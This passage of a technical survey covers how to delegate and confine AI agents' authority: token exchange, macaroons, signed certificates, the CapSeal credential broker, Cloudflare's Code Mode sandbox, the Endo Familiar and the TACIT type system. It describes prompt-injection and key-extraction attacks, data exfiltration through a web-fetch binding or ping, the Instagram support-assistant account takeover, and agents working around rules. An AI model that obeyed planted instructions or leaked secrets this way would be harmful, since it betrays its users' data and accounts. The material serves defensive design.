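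This removes most opportunities for an employee to approve a false server, because the identity provider issues grants only for servers the company has approved. It doesn't limit the agent's access to a specific task, because the provider bases its decision on factors such as the employee's role, and the client can then call the MCP server directly any number of times until the token expires. According to the documentation, revocation takes effect immediately. In the flow it describes, however, the client contacts the provider only to obtain a grant, so an access token already in use would normally keep working until it expired. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens, which would limit the delay.

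The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has finished only some of the specifications these designs use. RFC 8707 and RFC 9207 (the standard for naming the sender) are complete, but both predate MCP and cover OAuth in general. The July 2026 specification still cites drafts of OAuth 2.1 and of the format clients now use to describe themselves to authorization servers. The ID-JAG is also an IETF draft, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. None of the standards listed in the core specification defines how an agent should pass a narrower grant to a sub-agent.

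### The seven properties of sharing

That gap is the subject of the draft report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation by Bucci and colleagues, which Karp edited. It is at a very early stage, with the status "Pre-Draft" and an abstract that consists of a reminder to add one. Its core is a list by Marc Stiegler, another long-standing capability designer, of what people rely on when they share things in the physical world:

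- **Dynamic:** people can share without undue delay.
- **Attenuated:** they can share part of what they have.
- **Chained:** the recipient can share it further.
- **Composable:** someone can use grants from different sources in one request.
- **Revocable:** whoever shared something can take it back.
- **Accountable:** whoever shares something can hold someone responsible for its use.
- **Cross-organisation:** sharing works between organisations that don't trust each other.

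Stiegler originally listed six properties. Karp (2026) explained in *Delegation technologies*, a discussion on the cap-talk mailing list, that he had added revocation with Stiegler's agreement. Another member, Matt Rice, objected that revocation already follows from the first two properties, since taking access back is the extreme case of narrowing it. Miller also likes to call revocation "temporal attenuation". Karp wanted to include revocation anyway, partly because readers might otherwise believe the old criticism that capabilities can't be revoked.

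The report distinguishes delegation from impersonation with the example of a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. If you tell Alice your code, she can get in by impersonating you, but you can't exclude her without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came. Delegation requires giving Alice her own access, which you can revoke separately and whose use the club can attribute to her. By this standard, an agent that logs in with its user's password or full token is impersonating the user.

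Many systems forbid the recipient of a permission to pass it on. Bucci and colleagues argue that this makes them less secure. Suppose Alice lets Bob query and update a database but forbids further delegation, and Bob wants to run a program that only makes queries. Bob can give the program his own credentials, but then it can also update the database and do anything else those credentials allow. Or he can relay the program's requests himself, which is slower. Either way, everything appears in the logs under Bob's name. If he could delegate, he could give the program only the power to query, and its requests would be logged under its own identity.

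The argument is stronger for agents in that they have been known to work around rules that keep them from finishing a task. But a harness can keep credentials away from an agent and limit whom it can contact, which an employer can't easily do with Bob, so in that respect the argument is weaker. Even so, the report expects such control to work only in very restrictive environments, and an agent that can exchange messages with another agent can already relay requests for it. MCP's ban on passthrough stops one form of credential sharing, but the core rules provide no way to delegate instead.

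Accountability transfers less well to agents. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, Alice can hold Bob responsible for Dave's mistake, and Bob can in turn hold Carol responsible. An agent that lives for a few seconds can't be held responsible in this way. The report compares its identifier to the serial number of a car that has hit yours, when you want to find the driver. It adds, however, that blaming whoever wrote the prompt may also be unfair, since an agent can do something harmful in response to an innocent request.

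### One chain by token exchange

Suppose Dana asks an assistant to total the invoices in her November folder. The assistant starts a sub-agent for that folder, and the sub-agent uses a conversion tool to extract the text of one invoice. Each needs less access than the one before.

With token exchange, the holder of a token presents it to a central service to request a new one. The service checks that the new grant is no broader than the old one, stores a record like a row of this table, and returns a random string.

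| Holder | Token | Derived from | May read | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | T1 | Dana's own token | The Invoices folder | 17:00 |
| Sub-agent | T2 | T1 | The November subfolder | 14:30 |
| Conversion tool | T3 | T2 | One invoice in that subfolder | 14:05 |

When the tool presents T3, the file store's verifier looks up the record and follows the "derived from" column back to Dana. It checks that every grant in the chain is still active and covers the file. Bucci and colleagues mention an implementation that needed one table lookup for each delegation and one for the request, which would make four here. That is fast enough for a server that handles thousands of requests a second.

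If the sub-agent misbehaves, the assistant asks the service to revoke T2. T3 also stops working, because the verifier finds a revoked grant in its chain, but T1 still works. Karp insists that revoking a grant must also revoke every grant derived from it. Otherwise a holder could pass its access to another party it controls and keep acting through that party after losing its own grant.

OAuth's standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, leaves each deployment to decide whether cancelling a token also cancels the tokens derived from it. A token can list the parties that acted earlier in the delegation chain, but the standard treats them as information only and doesn't let the verifier base access decisions on them.

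### The same chain with a macaroon or certificates

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. It relies on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a key and a text into a short string from which nobody can recover the key. The file store has a secret key K. It gives Dana an identifier, id, and the hash s₀. Whoever passes the macaroon on adds a restriction c, called a caveat, and replaces the hash:

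s₀ = H(K, id)

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁), for the assistant

s₂ = H(s₁, c₂), for the sub-agent

s₃ = H(s₂, c₃), for the conversion tool

Here c₁ limits access to the Invoices folder until 17:00, and c₂ and c₃ add the limits in the next two rows of the table. The tool receives id, all three caveats and s₃, but none of the earlier hashes. The file store starts from K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. The tool can add further caveats, but it can't delete c₃, because the shorter list would need s₂, which the tool can't calculate from s₃.

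To make a single link revocable, the assistant can include in c₂ the condition that "grant 52" is still active. If the file store puts grant 52 on its list of revoked grants, the sub-agent and the tool lose access. The assistant's own macaroon still works because it doesn't contain that condition. The file store needs a rule about who may revoke grant 52, and it has to keep the entry only until 14:30, when the grant expires anyway.

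Signed certificates can narrow authority in the same way. Each holder has a secret key and a public key. Dana signs a certificate saying that the assistant, identified by its public key, may read the Invoices folder until 17:00. The assistant signs a narrower certificate for the sub-agent's key, and the sub-agent signs one for the tool's key. The tool signs its request with its secret key and sends all three certificates with it. The verifier checks every signature, confirms that each signer after Dana is the holder named in the previous certificate, and checks that no certificate grants more than the one before it. To cut off the sub-agent, the assistant tells the file store to stop honouring the second certificate.

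A thief can use a copied macaroon but cannot use a copied certificate without the matching secret key. Certificates also prove who made each delegation, whereas a note in a macaroon that a grant is "for the sub-agent" is just text that an earlier holder added. However, checking a long chain of certificate signatures takes much more computation than checking a macaroon's hashes.

All these methods can fail to revoke a grant in time if the network is down. Rice suggested grants that expire unless the giver renews them, for example every hour. Karp considered that a good backup but not a replacement, because the giver may want to withdraw a grant before it expires.

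### How the methods compare

Bucci and colleagues don't score technologies against the seven properties, but the invoice example makes a rough comparison possible.

| Property | Shared password | MCP access token | Token exchange | Macaroon | Signed certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Yes | Needs the authorization server and usually the user | Yes, if the service is reachable | Yes, even offline | Yes, even offline |
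| Attenuated | No | By scope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chained | Only by sharing it again | Only through a new authorization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Composable | No | One token per request | If the verifier accepts several | If the verifier accepts several | If the verifier accepts several |
| Revocable | Only for everyone at once | The whole token | Each link, if the service keeps the chain | Each link, with a suitable caveat | Each link |
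| Accountable | No | To a user and an application | To each recorded holder | Weakly | To each key |
| Cross-organisation | Yes, at great risk | With an authorization server both accept | With a service both trust | Yes | Yes |

Certificates do best on this list, but the list omits some of what an agent's user needs. A composable system lets an agent use a grant to read Dana's private files and a grant to write to an outside website in the same task. If the agent also reads strangers' text, it has the combination of abilities that Willison warns against in his trifecta. The report describes a restriction it calls continuity, which fixes a set of permissions at the start of a task so that the agent can't mix in others by accident. It adds that a system must also let people combine permissions on purpose, since they often do.

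### Credentials an agent can use but not see

Each method depends on keeping the token, the hash or a signing key secret. Bucci and colleagues doubt that an agent can do this, since someone may find a cleverer version of the prompt "Tell me your private key." An MCP client can keep its token out of the model's context, because the client's own code attaches the token to each request. This helps less when a coding agent can run commands and read the files or settings where a developer stores keys. Karp proposes having an ordinary program hold the secrets and use them on the agent's behalf.

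*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) implements such a program, called a broker. The agent knows a credential only by name and asks the broker for permission to use it for a particular action. For example, it might ask to use `OPENAI_API_KEY` to send requests to one path on `api.example.com`, with a body in a specified format. The broker's policy can grant the request, deny it or require further approval. If the policy grants it, the agent receives a handle for that action.

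The agent then sends the handle and the body of its request. The broker checks that the handle has not expired, been revoked or exceeded its quota, and that the request is not a copy of an earlier one. It also checks the request's destination, size and format, and rejects any login header the agent tries to supply. If the request passes these checks, the broker adds the real key and sends it. It removes credentials from the reply before the agent sees it, and records the action in a tamper-evident log.

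CapSeal's broker also runs commands on remote machines itself, over SSH, a common protocol for remote login. Developers often instead give a program access to a socket that will sign any SSH login, which hides the key but lets the program use it anywhere. One grant in the tests specified the machine, the user and how the command had to begin, and allowed at most three arguments and 2,048 bytes of output. It also specified the machine's cryptographic identity, so that an attacker couldn't substitute another machine under the same name.

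The evaluation supports a narrower claim than the one made for CapSeal's design. When prompts asked agents to reveal an API key, two ordinary setups that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. In the SSH tests, none of the three systems leaked a key. None of them allowed a credential to be used on a forbidden host, path or command either, so these tests can't show that CapSeal's restrictions made a difference. Every harmless request succeeded. The prompts were fixed, and an adaptive attacker might have done better against all three systems.

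The broker added little delay. A typical web request took 0.31 milliseconds through the broker and 0.16 directly, and an SSH command took 7.68 milliseconds instead of 7.47. These figures exclude the language model's own running time, which would usually be far longer. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control the user's whole computer, since an attacker who did could read the key from the broker's memory.

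CapSeal's handle is much closer to a real capability than CaMeL's labels, because it names an action and carries the right to perform it. Still, a misled agent can use the handle for anything within its limits. If the permitted request has a free-text field, the agent can put a private document in it, and the broker will send the document with a valid key.

The handle also differs from an object capability in that it works only in the session that requested it. This makes a stolen copy useless, but it also means the assistant can't share its access by giving a sub-agent a copy. CapSeal's protocol has operations to request, use and revoke a handle, but none to delegate one. The sub-agent must ask the broker for its own handle, or the assistant must relay the sub-agent's requests, as Bob did for his program.

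## September 2025 to mid-2026: running agent-written code with only the objects it is given

An assistant that uses CapSeal can't pass its handle to a sub-agent. In a program built on object capabilities, code can pass on access simply by passing an argument to a function. Agents could not easily do this while they acted only through tool calls, because a model produces text. It has to name a file or a recipient in a string, and the harness has to decide what that string may refer to. But a model can also write a program whose variables can hold live references, which a string can't replace.

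*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program in a traditional capability system receives all its powers at its entry point and must pass them to every function that needs them. Existing software usually has to be restructured to do this. Having an agent write code for each task also avoids most of this work, because the program is new and may be only ten lines long.

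Between September 2025 and mid-2026, three projects restricted agent-written code to the objects it was given. Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and programs, offered this as a commercial service. The Endo project built an agent on JavaScript tools that capability designers had developed over many years. Odersky's group at EPFL, a Swiss university, used a compiler that also checks where secret data can go.

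### Code Mode and the worker loader

An MCP application normally gives the model a list of tools, and the model calls them one at a time. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, 2025) describes Cloudflare software that instead converts the tools of each connected MCP server into functions in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with type descriptions. The model then has only one tool, which runs code. The model writes a program that calls the functions, and it sees only what the program prints.

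The program runs in an isolate, a separate instance of Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. A supervisor starts the isolate through an interface called the Worker Loader ("worker" is Cloudflare's name for a program it hosts) and controls what the program can access. The sketch below simplifies an example from *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta, 2026) and changes some names.

```
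// The supervisor narrows its own access to a chat room
const readOnlyChat = { getHistory: n => room.getHistory(n) };

let worker = env.LOADER.load({
  mainModule: "task.js",
  modules: { "task.js": codeFromModel },
  env: { CHAT: readOnlyChat },    // the only outside object
  globalOutbound: null            // no network
});

// Inside codeFromModel
let recent = await env.CHAT.getHistory(200);
return recent.filter(m => m.author == "alice");
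```

`CHAT` is a binding, a live reference to an object outside the sandbox. When the model's code calls `getHistory`, the call goes to the supervisor, which passes it to the chat service. The full chat room also has a function for posting messages, but the supervisor left it out of the narrower object that `CHAT` refers to, so the model's code cannot post, even if a stranger's message contains instructions to do so.

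Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Cloudflare's Workers platform, announced the loader on 26 September 2025 in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025), a message to Friam, a discussion group of capability designers. He called it "a capability-based permissions model". He wrote that the platform had always granted its programs access to outside resources in this way, but that a program could now start another one on the spot and choose its bindings. He also wrote that people increasingly saw this as the right model for agents, and that it was much easier than filtering traffic.

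Varda and colleagues explain that filtering an agent's requests to an existing web service is harder than writing a small wrapper with only the permitted functions. A filter has to interpret each request before allowing or blocking it, and requests have many headers and parameters that could matter. Cloudflare also supports filtering, for agents that need a familiar web interface.

Bindings also keep credentials out of the sandbox, because the supervisor adds access tokens to outgoing requests, as CapSeal's broker does. Varda and Pai conclude that the model can't possibly write code that leaks a key. This is true of the supervisor's own tokens, but the code could still leak a key that a tool returns as data, such as one in a repository file.

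### Where the sandbox can still leak

Code Mode blocks network access, but a developer who uses the loader directly has to block it themselves by setting `globalOutbound: null`, which is easy to forget. If they leave it out, the new program inherits its parent's ambient network access, according to the notes published with *Gadgets* (Varda, 2026), a talk at an engineering conference.

A binding can also restore network access that the sandbox removed. The example server in *Code Mode* offers documentation for a software project, and one of its four functions fetches the content of any web address. Code that holds this function can send a request anywhere, even though it has no network access of its own. If it also holds a binding to private data, it can put the data in the address it requests, as the attack on Claude Code did with `ping`. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the code lacks permission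 to use the network but still has authority over it. Whoever writes the supervisor has to notice this risk in an interface that the software generated automatically from someone else's server.

Code Mode doesn't keep untrusted text away from the planner either, because the model may print anything, including a hostile message. Intermediate results can stay inside the program, much as Willison's controller kept them in variables, but the purpose here is to save tokens.

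### Token savings and speed are separate claims

Much of Cloudflare's case for Code Mode is about model performance and token use rather than security. Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than they make tool calls because their training data includes millions of real software projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. Varda and colleagues report that converting an MCP server into a TypeScript interface can cut token use by 81%. They also describe a server that exposes Cloudflare's entire API through two tools in under 1,000 tokens. These token savings would be the same in a sandbox with unrestricted network access.

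The claimed speed has some bearing on security because it lets a supervisor create a new isolate for each program and throw it away afterwards. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds, about 100 times faster than a typical container, the more common kind of sandbox. Containers take hundreds of milliseconds to start, so developers are tempted to reuse them for several tasks, and one task can then leave something behind for the next.

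Varda and colleagues acknowledge that isolates also have a drawback, because security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that separates virtual machines. Cloudflare compensates with a second layer of sandboxing and installs V8's security patches within hours. People who run the open-source version of the platform themselves don't get those protections, and its documentation warns that it is not a hardened sandbox by itself. None of Cloudflare's announcements reports how the system performed against prompt injection, so the case for its security rests on its design and the company's record of running strangers' code.

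### Applications that can contain their own bugs

Varda had tried capability-based hosting for personal applications before, but it found no market. By his own account, the security model was sound, but ordinary people couldn't write the applications. Agents can write them, and in the platform Varda demonstrated in 2026, each item in a user's workspace is a "gadget", a small application with its own code and data. Two slide decks, for example, are two separate gadgets.

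One of his decks needed a drawing that the slide application didn't support. Claude added a box for pasting in SVG, a format for describing images as text, and then wrote the SVG itself. SVG can contain JavaScript, so a carelessly written input box is a well-known security hole. Varda told the audience that this didn't matter. The part of the gadget that runs in the browser can send messages only to the page around it. The page relays them to the gadget's server code, which runs in a worker with no outside access, so injected code would have nowhere to send stolen data.

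Varda's further claim that no security bug in such code could matter is too strong, since injected code could still vandalise the deck. The isolation also weakens once the user connects the gadget to an outside service, which most useful gadgets will need. But the design moves one important decision out of the generated code. The platform decides who may open each gadget, and because a gadget holds only one deck, its code never has to decide which visitor may see which deck.

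These personal applications are one of three parts of Cloudflare's open-source platform, Cloudflare OS. The other two are a workspace for agents and a framework for access to a company's data. InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS* (2026) names Varda as the lead architect and describes the platform as built on a capability-based model.

### The Endo Familiar

Endo is a JavaScript framework for running code that its user doesn't fully trust. MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, and Agoric, which makes software for blockchains, already rely on its core to confine plugins and smart contracts. According to Endo's own history, the framework builds on decades of work by Mark Miller, who created the capability language E and helped develop two earlier systems for confining JavaScript. Another key figure in that history is Kris Kowal, who wrote the CommonJS module system that Node.js made popular. Kowal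 led the effort to build the Endo Familiar, an agent based on Endo.

Plain JavaScript is a poor base for object capabilities because all the code in a program shares the same built-in objects. A plugin can, for example, replace a standard list function and then watch or change every list the rest of the program uses it on. Endo adds `lockdown`, which freezes the shared built-in objects; `harden`, which makes other objects equally tamper-proof; and "compartments", which run code with the global objects and modules its host supplies. Confined code can then obtain a capability only as an argument, a return value, a global object or a module. It can't guess one, because JavaScript has no way to turn a number or a string into a reference to an existing object.

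Users, however, need names for the things they grant. Endo's Pet Dæmon, a background program, lets people store capabilities under "pet names", which they choose themselves. If Dana gives an agent access to one file and the agent stores it as `minutes`, a hostile email can't make the agent open `payroll` unless the agent has an entry under that name. The agent still selects capabilities by writing strings, but it can select only those it already holds. It can still confuse `minutes` with another of its own entries, which is a smaller version of Hardy's problem.

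*Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, a short proposal by Kowal, describes the plan for the agent. The agent would run as a plugin with no user interface. It would have its own store of pet names, one worker for running code, a way to exchange messages with the user, and the ability to ask for further capabilities and save them. When the model wrote a program, the plugin would create a request to run it, which the user would see.

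The Decentralized Cooperation Foundation, which backs Endo, published the demonstration in 2026 as *Containing AI Agents: The Endo Familiar Demo*. *The Instagram Hack Was an AI Confinement Failure* (2026), an article by a supporter of the project, describes how the agent's access grew:

| The agent's task | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Learn what to do | One instruction document, to read |
| Save a result | One designated file, to write |
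| Count the letters in a string | A compartment in which to run code |
| Look through a folder | That folder, to view |
| Summarise a remote folder | An object that behaves like a local folder |

In the last step the files are on another machine. Endo lets a program call a remote object the same way it calls a local one, so the agent needs no network access, and no server address or password has to pass through the model's context.

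Letter counting illustrates the difference between running code and giving it power over other things. Code in a compartment with no outside objects can do any calculation, but it can't affect anything beyond the compartment except by using up processor time and memory.

Code can also derive a narrower capability and hand it back. Suppose the agent needs to add lines to a log in Dana's project folder. It could write the following function, with invented names, and ask Dana to run it on the folder:

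```
(folder) => {
  const log = folder.file("log.txt");
  return harden({ add: line => log.append(line) });
}
```

The function returns a new object with a single operation, and Dana can give the agent this object instead of the folder. The object keeps its reference to the file in a private variable that its holder can't read, and `harden` prevents anyone from altering the object afterwards. The agent has in effect written its own attenuated grant, and the folder's designers didn't have to foresee a log-only permission.

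But the function has access to the whole folder while it runs. A misled agent could write a function that returns the folder itself or copies several files into the log, and Dana would have to catch this by reading the code. Three lines are easy to check for someone who reads JavaScript, but many users don't. They would again be approving requests they can't judge, as with CaMeL's prompts.

### What confinement would have changed at Instagram

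*The Instagram Hack Was an AI Confinement Failure* also uses the demonstration to explain a real attack. At the end of May 2026, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address, and when the attackers repeated the code back, it gave them a password reset link. The article attributes the attack to ambient authority, because the assistant could change the settings of any account for anyone who asked in the right way. An assistant whose only capability was to send a reset link to the account's confirmed address could not have given the attackers that link.

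The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy would also turn away honest customers who have lost access to their old address, which is a common reason to contact support. Capabilities would have kept the chatbot from deciding when such a customer may receive the stronger capability, but another part of Meta's system would still have had to decide whether the customer had proved their identity. The attackers said the trick failed on every account that required a second login factor.

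The article also claims that an agent confined this way cannot be manipulated into doing anything outside its grants. This is a fair description of the design, provided the confinement has no bugs and the granted objects do no more than the user believes. The demonstration shows that an agent can do small jobs under such limits, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would lack something it needs during a long job, or how carefully people would answer its requests.

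### Types that list a function's powers

Code Mode and Endo control which objects a program can reach, but they don't stop it from moving data between those objects. Odersky and colleagues built TACIT ("Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types") to catch such leaks before the code runs.

A type tells a compiler what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text. Scala 3, a programming language that Odersky created, has an experimental feature called capture checking, which adds a list of the capabilities that a value may hold on to. In this sketch, `report` is a file that the program may write:

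```
(s: String) => report.write(s)     // String ->{report} Unit
(s: String) => s.length            // String -> Int
```

The first function's type includes `report` because the function needs that capability. The second function's type lists no capabilities, so the function is pure, meaning it can calculate a result but can't write a file, use the network or affect anything else. The compiler infers these types and prevents code from running if it uses a capability its type doesn't declare.

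TACIT uses purity to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a folder marked as classified, it receives the text inside a wrapper of type `Classified`. The wrapper has an operation, `map`, which applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again, but `map` accepts only pure functions:

```
secret.map(t => t.length)                      // accepted
secret.map(t => { report.write(t); t })        // rejected
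```

The agent's code can therefore work on the secret without being able to send it anywhere. The paper calls this "local purity" because the rest of the program may still write files and use the network. Only another operation, `reveal`, can extract the wrapper's contents, and it requires a capability that the agent doesn't have.

The same types limit how long a grant lasts. A program asks for a folder and supplies a block of code to run with it:

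```
requestFileSystem("/project") { fs =>
  fs.access("README.md").read() }              // accepted
requestFileSystem("/project") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("README.md").read() }        // rejected
```

The compiler accepts the first block, which returns text, and rejects the second, which returns a function that still holds `fs` and could read the file later. The compiler proves before the program runs that nothing will hold the folder after the block ends, whereas a caretaker cuts off access while the program is running.

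Classical object-capability rules forbid global objects that give any part of a program powers it wasn't explicitly passed. TACIT relaxes this rule because a function that uses such an object must list it in its type, and so can't be treated as pure. This spares programmers much of the tedious argument passing that made older systems awkward.

### Working with secrets that the agent can't see

Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to compare two sets of confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The main model runs in the cloud, and they treat it as untrusted, even as deliberately helping the attacker. It writes the program but must not see the contracts. A second model, which runs locally and has no tools, reads the contracts. The function that calls it accepts a `Classified` text and returns a `Classified` summary.

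If the program prints the summary, the user's screen shows the real text, while the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the cloud model writes code that prints `summary.map(_.length)`, and only the user sees the number. Users can defeat this protection by copying the summary into their next message, since anything they type goes to the cloud model.

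TACIT keeps secrets from its planner, whereas Willison kept text from his privileged model to protect it from hostile instructions. Public web pages and ordinary tool results still enter the cloud model's context, and the paper accepts that hostile instructions in them may take over the model. The compiler protects against this by applying the same checks to any code the model then writes.

This guarantee for secret data is stronger than CaMeL's because it doesn't depend on an honest planner, which was Miller's condition for a hard guarantee. An agent can't write the five-line program that got a bank balance past CaMeL, because comparing a classified balance with a threshold gives a classified answer. Code outside `map` can't read that answer, so it can't branch on it.

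The guarantee has exceptions. Code inside `map` can take longer for some secrets than for others, so measuring the delay can reveal something about the secret. Programs outside Scala are a larger gap. If the agent may run a command such as `git diff`, the compiler cannot check what that command does, and safety depends on the list of permitted commands. The paper recommends adding an ordinary sandbox for this reason.

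*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, corrects a mistake in the type system. In Scala, a value called `Try` stores either a result or the error that prevented it, and TACIT uses such values to stop errors from carrying information out. The earlier rules treated every `Try` as pure, but opening one can raise the stored error again, and the power to do so is a capability. The rules did not miss file and network capabilities in this way. The new rules sort capabilities into kinds, so that a `Try` keeps only the kind that concerns errors and similar jumps in control flow. The safety proofs, checked by the proof assistant Lean 4, cover a small model of the language but not the full compiler or TACIT's library, which users still have to trust.

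### The experiments

Odersky and colleagues first tested whether the agent leaked secrets. It worked on a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted instructions, some of which included ready-made code for reading the secrets. In 11 further tasks the user was the attacker and either asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text.

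| Model | Secrets | Leaks in 120 trials with planted text | Leaks in 11 trials with a hostile user | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 0 | 2 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain | 3 | 8 | 88.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |

Wrapping the secrets stopped all 13 leaks. The planted text was a weak test of the type system, because it rarely worked even on plain secrets and the attacks were fixed in advance. Stronger support for the result is that the compiler would reject a leaking program whoever wrote it. Sonnet may have completed fewer tasks with plain secrets because it often ran out of time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

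The group also ran TACIT on AgentDojo with two models that had CaMeL results available. One of 1,926 attacks counted as a success, though it was harmless. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker recommended another. CaMeL also let through one attack. The systems differed more in how much work they finished.

| Tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini, CaMeL | o4-mini, TACIT |
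|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The paper calls these results comparable, but that overstates how well TACIT did with o4-mini on the workspace and Slack tasks. The comparison also has no run without a defence, so it can't show which attacks the types blocked and which the models ignored.

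A final set of tests checked whether models can write such code, given how little capture-checked Scala exists for them to learn from. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with typed Scala and 43.3% without it. In the customer-service tests, the compiler rejected at most 7.9% of programs on the first attempt, and the models usually fixed them in one or two more attempts.

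These figures are encouraging for anyone worried that a strict checker would hinder agents, but the customer-service tests were not very demanding. In the paper's example, the function for cancelling a reservation takes the reservation number as plain text, so any program that can call the function can cancel any reservation. Using a capability for one customer's booking would have tested more of the capability approach.

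### What each system checks and trusts

| | Code Mode | Endo Familiar | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Which outside objects the program can call | Which objects the program can reach | Which objects each function can use or keep |
| When | While the program runs | While it runs, after any review by the user | Before it runs, with file paths checked again at run time |
| What must be trusted | V8, Cloudflare's extra defences, the supervisor and the services behind the bindings | The JavaScript engine, Endo's hardening code, the granted objects and the user's judgement | The Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the code and any local model that reads secrets |
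| Data moving between two granted objects | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Blocked if the data is wrapped |

TACIT's main advantage, shown in the last row, comes from checking code before it runs. Odersky and colleagues note that older capability languages, including Miller's E, control access only while a program runs and so can't guarantee that code is pure. The advantage of Cloudflare's approach is that it works with ordinary JavaScript and existing MCP servers. TACIT needs about 1,000 lines of shared library code, written by people who understand capture checking, and each new set of tools in the customer-service tests needed a few hundred more lines.

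The approaches can also be combined. A supervisor could run type-checked code inside an isolate, so that a flaw in the compiler would not expose the whole machine. Odersky and colleagues suggest combining TACIT with sandboxes in this way. They also propose letting an agent give a sub-agent some of its capabilities while the compiler checks that the sub-agent's code uses only those, but they have not yet tested this with several agents.

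### What a granted power still allows

The agent from the earlier example, which is allowed to read Dana's mailbox and reply to a stranger, could still copy private mail into its reply under Code Mode or Endo. TACIT would block this if the mailbox returned its messages as `Classified`. But it would also block a legitimate reply that quotes one of them, unless the library's author had provided a way to send classified text to approved people.

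Local purity doesn't prevent damage. A file handle in TACIT can read, overwrite, or delete the file, so an agent with access to a project folder can delete everything in it. The types show that a function uses the folder, but not whether Dana wanted the files deleted. A narrower object with no delete operation would help, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

Cloudflare OS therefore brings people back into decisions about actions with outside effects. It connects to each service through a component called a Gatekeeper, which offers the agent's code a set of functions, logs their use and can ask the user to approve an action. While the user decides, the Gatekeeper simulates the result so that the agent can keep working. If the user later refuses to let it send an email, for example, the agent may already have done an hour of work that assumes the email was sent.

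## Early 2026: capability designers disagree about how to confine an agent

Cloudflare's Gatekeeper asks for approval after an agent has read its data and chosen an action. In February and March 2026, members of Friam, the group where Varda had announced the worker loader, argued about whether a check that late belongs in a capability system. Part of the exchange began when Jasvir Nagra, who had worked on Google's Caja system for confining JavaScript in web pages, recommended a new project called IronCurtain (Nagra, 2026). The thread was mistakenly titled *ironclaw*, the name of a different project.

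To compare the arguments, suppose Dana asks a mail agent to read today's mail and answer Cal, an outside supplier, about a delivery date. The mailbox also holds Dana's bank statement, and any of today's messages may contain text planted by an attacker.

### IronCurtain's written constitution

Niels Provos, who built IronCurtain, had earlier helped divide the remote-login software OpenSSH into a small part with full privileges and a larger part with very few. He writes in the blog post *IronCurtain* that he began the project after OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people can control through WhatsApp, went viral. Within weeks, security researchers had found more than 40,000 exposed copies leaking keys and private conversations.

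Provos took the basic design from Code Mode and added a trusted process that allows or denies each function call from the agent's program, or asks the user. Coding agents that need a full command line run in a container with no network access and a fake API key. A proxy replaces the fake key with the real one when it forwards requests to the model's provider. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) quotes Provos as saying that every agent "goes through the same pipeline".

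IronCurtain's main addition is a way to write the policy. Dana would write a "constitution" in plain English. An example on IronCurtain's website lets the agent read all the user's mail and write to the user's contacts. The agent must ask before writing to anyone else, and may never delete anything permanently. IronCurtain's project notes describe how software and language models turn such a text into rules:

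1. Classify the arguments of each tool, for example as a path to read or a path to delete.
2. Translate the constitution into if-then rules, with phrases such as "my contacts" as named lists.
3. Fill in the lists, for example from an address book.
4. Write test cases based on the constitution and add a fixed set written by hand.
5. Run the tests on the real policy engine and repair the rules, at most twice. If the policy still fails, the process stops with an error.

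After that, ordinary code applies the rules and denies any call that no rule covers. If Cal is in Dana's contacts, the reply goes out. Otherwise the system asks Dana, unless Dana has switched on the "auto-approver", a small model that checks whether the user's latest message clearly requested the action. "Push my changes to origin" is enough to approve uploading code, but "go ahead" is not. According to IronCurtain's website, the auto-approver can approve a call or refer it to the user, but can't deny it.

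IronCurtain is a research prototype, and the mail policy is only an illustration. The prototype's included tools cover files, the version-control system Git, GitHub, the web and the agent's memory. According to the project notes, the compiler can compile a constitution incorrectly, so users should always review the compiled rules. This means that people who wrote the policy in English because formal rules were too hard for them still have to check formal rules.

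### Karp's proxy

In *Relevant to Jas's comments on my idea for AI agent safety* (Karp, 2026), Alan Karp, who had helped design HP's E-speak, quoted the part of the project's summary about sending every tool call through a policy engine and said it was pretty much his basic idea. Bucci and colleagues list Karp's proposal among things to prototype, under the name Agent Policy Enforcer (APE).

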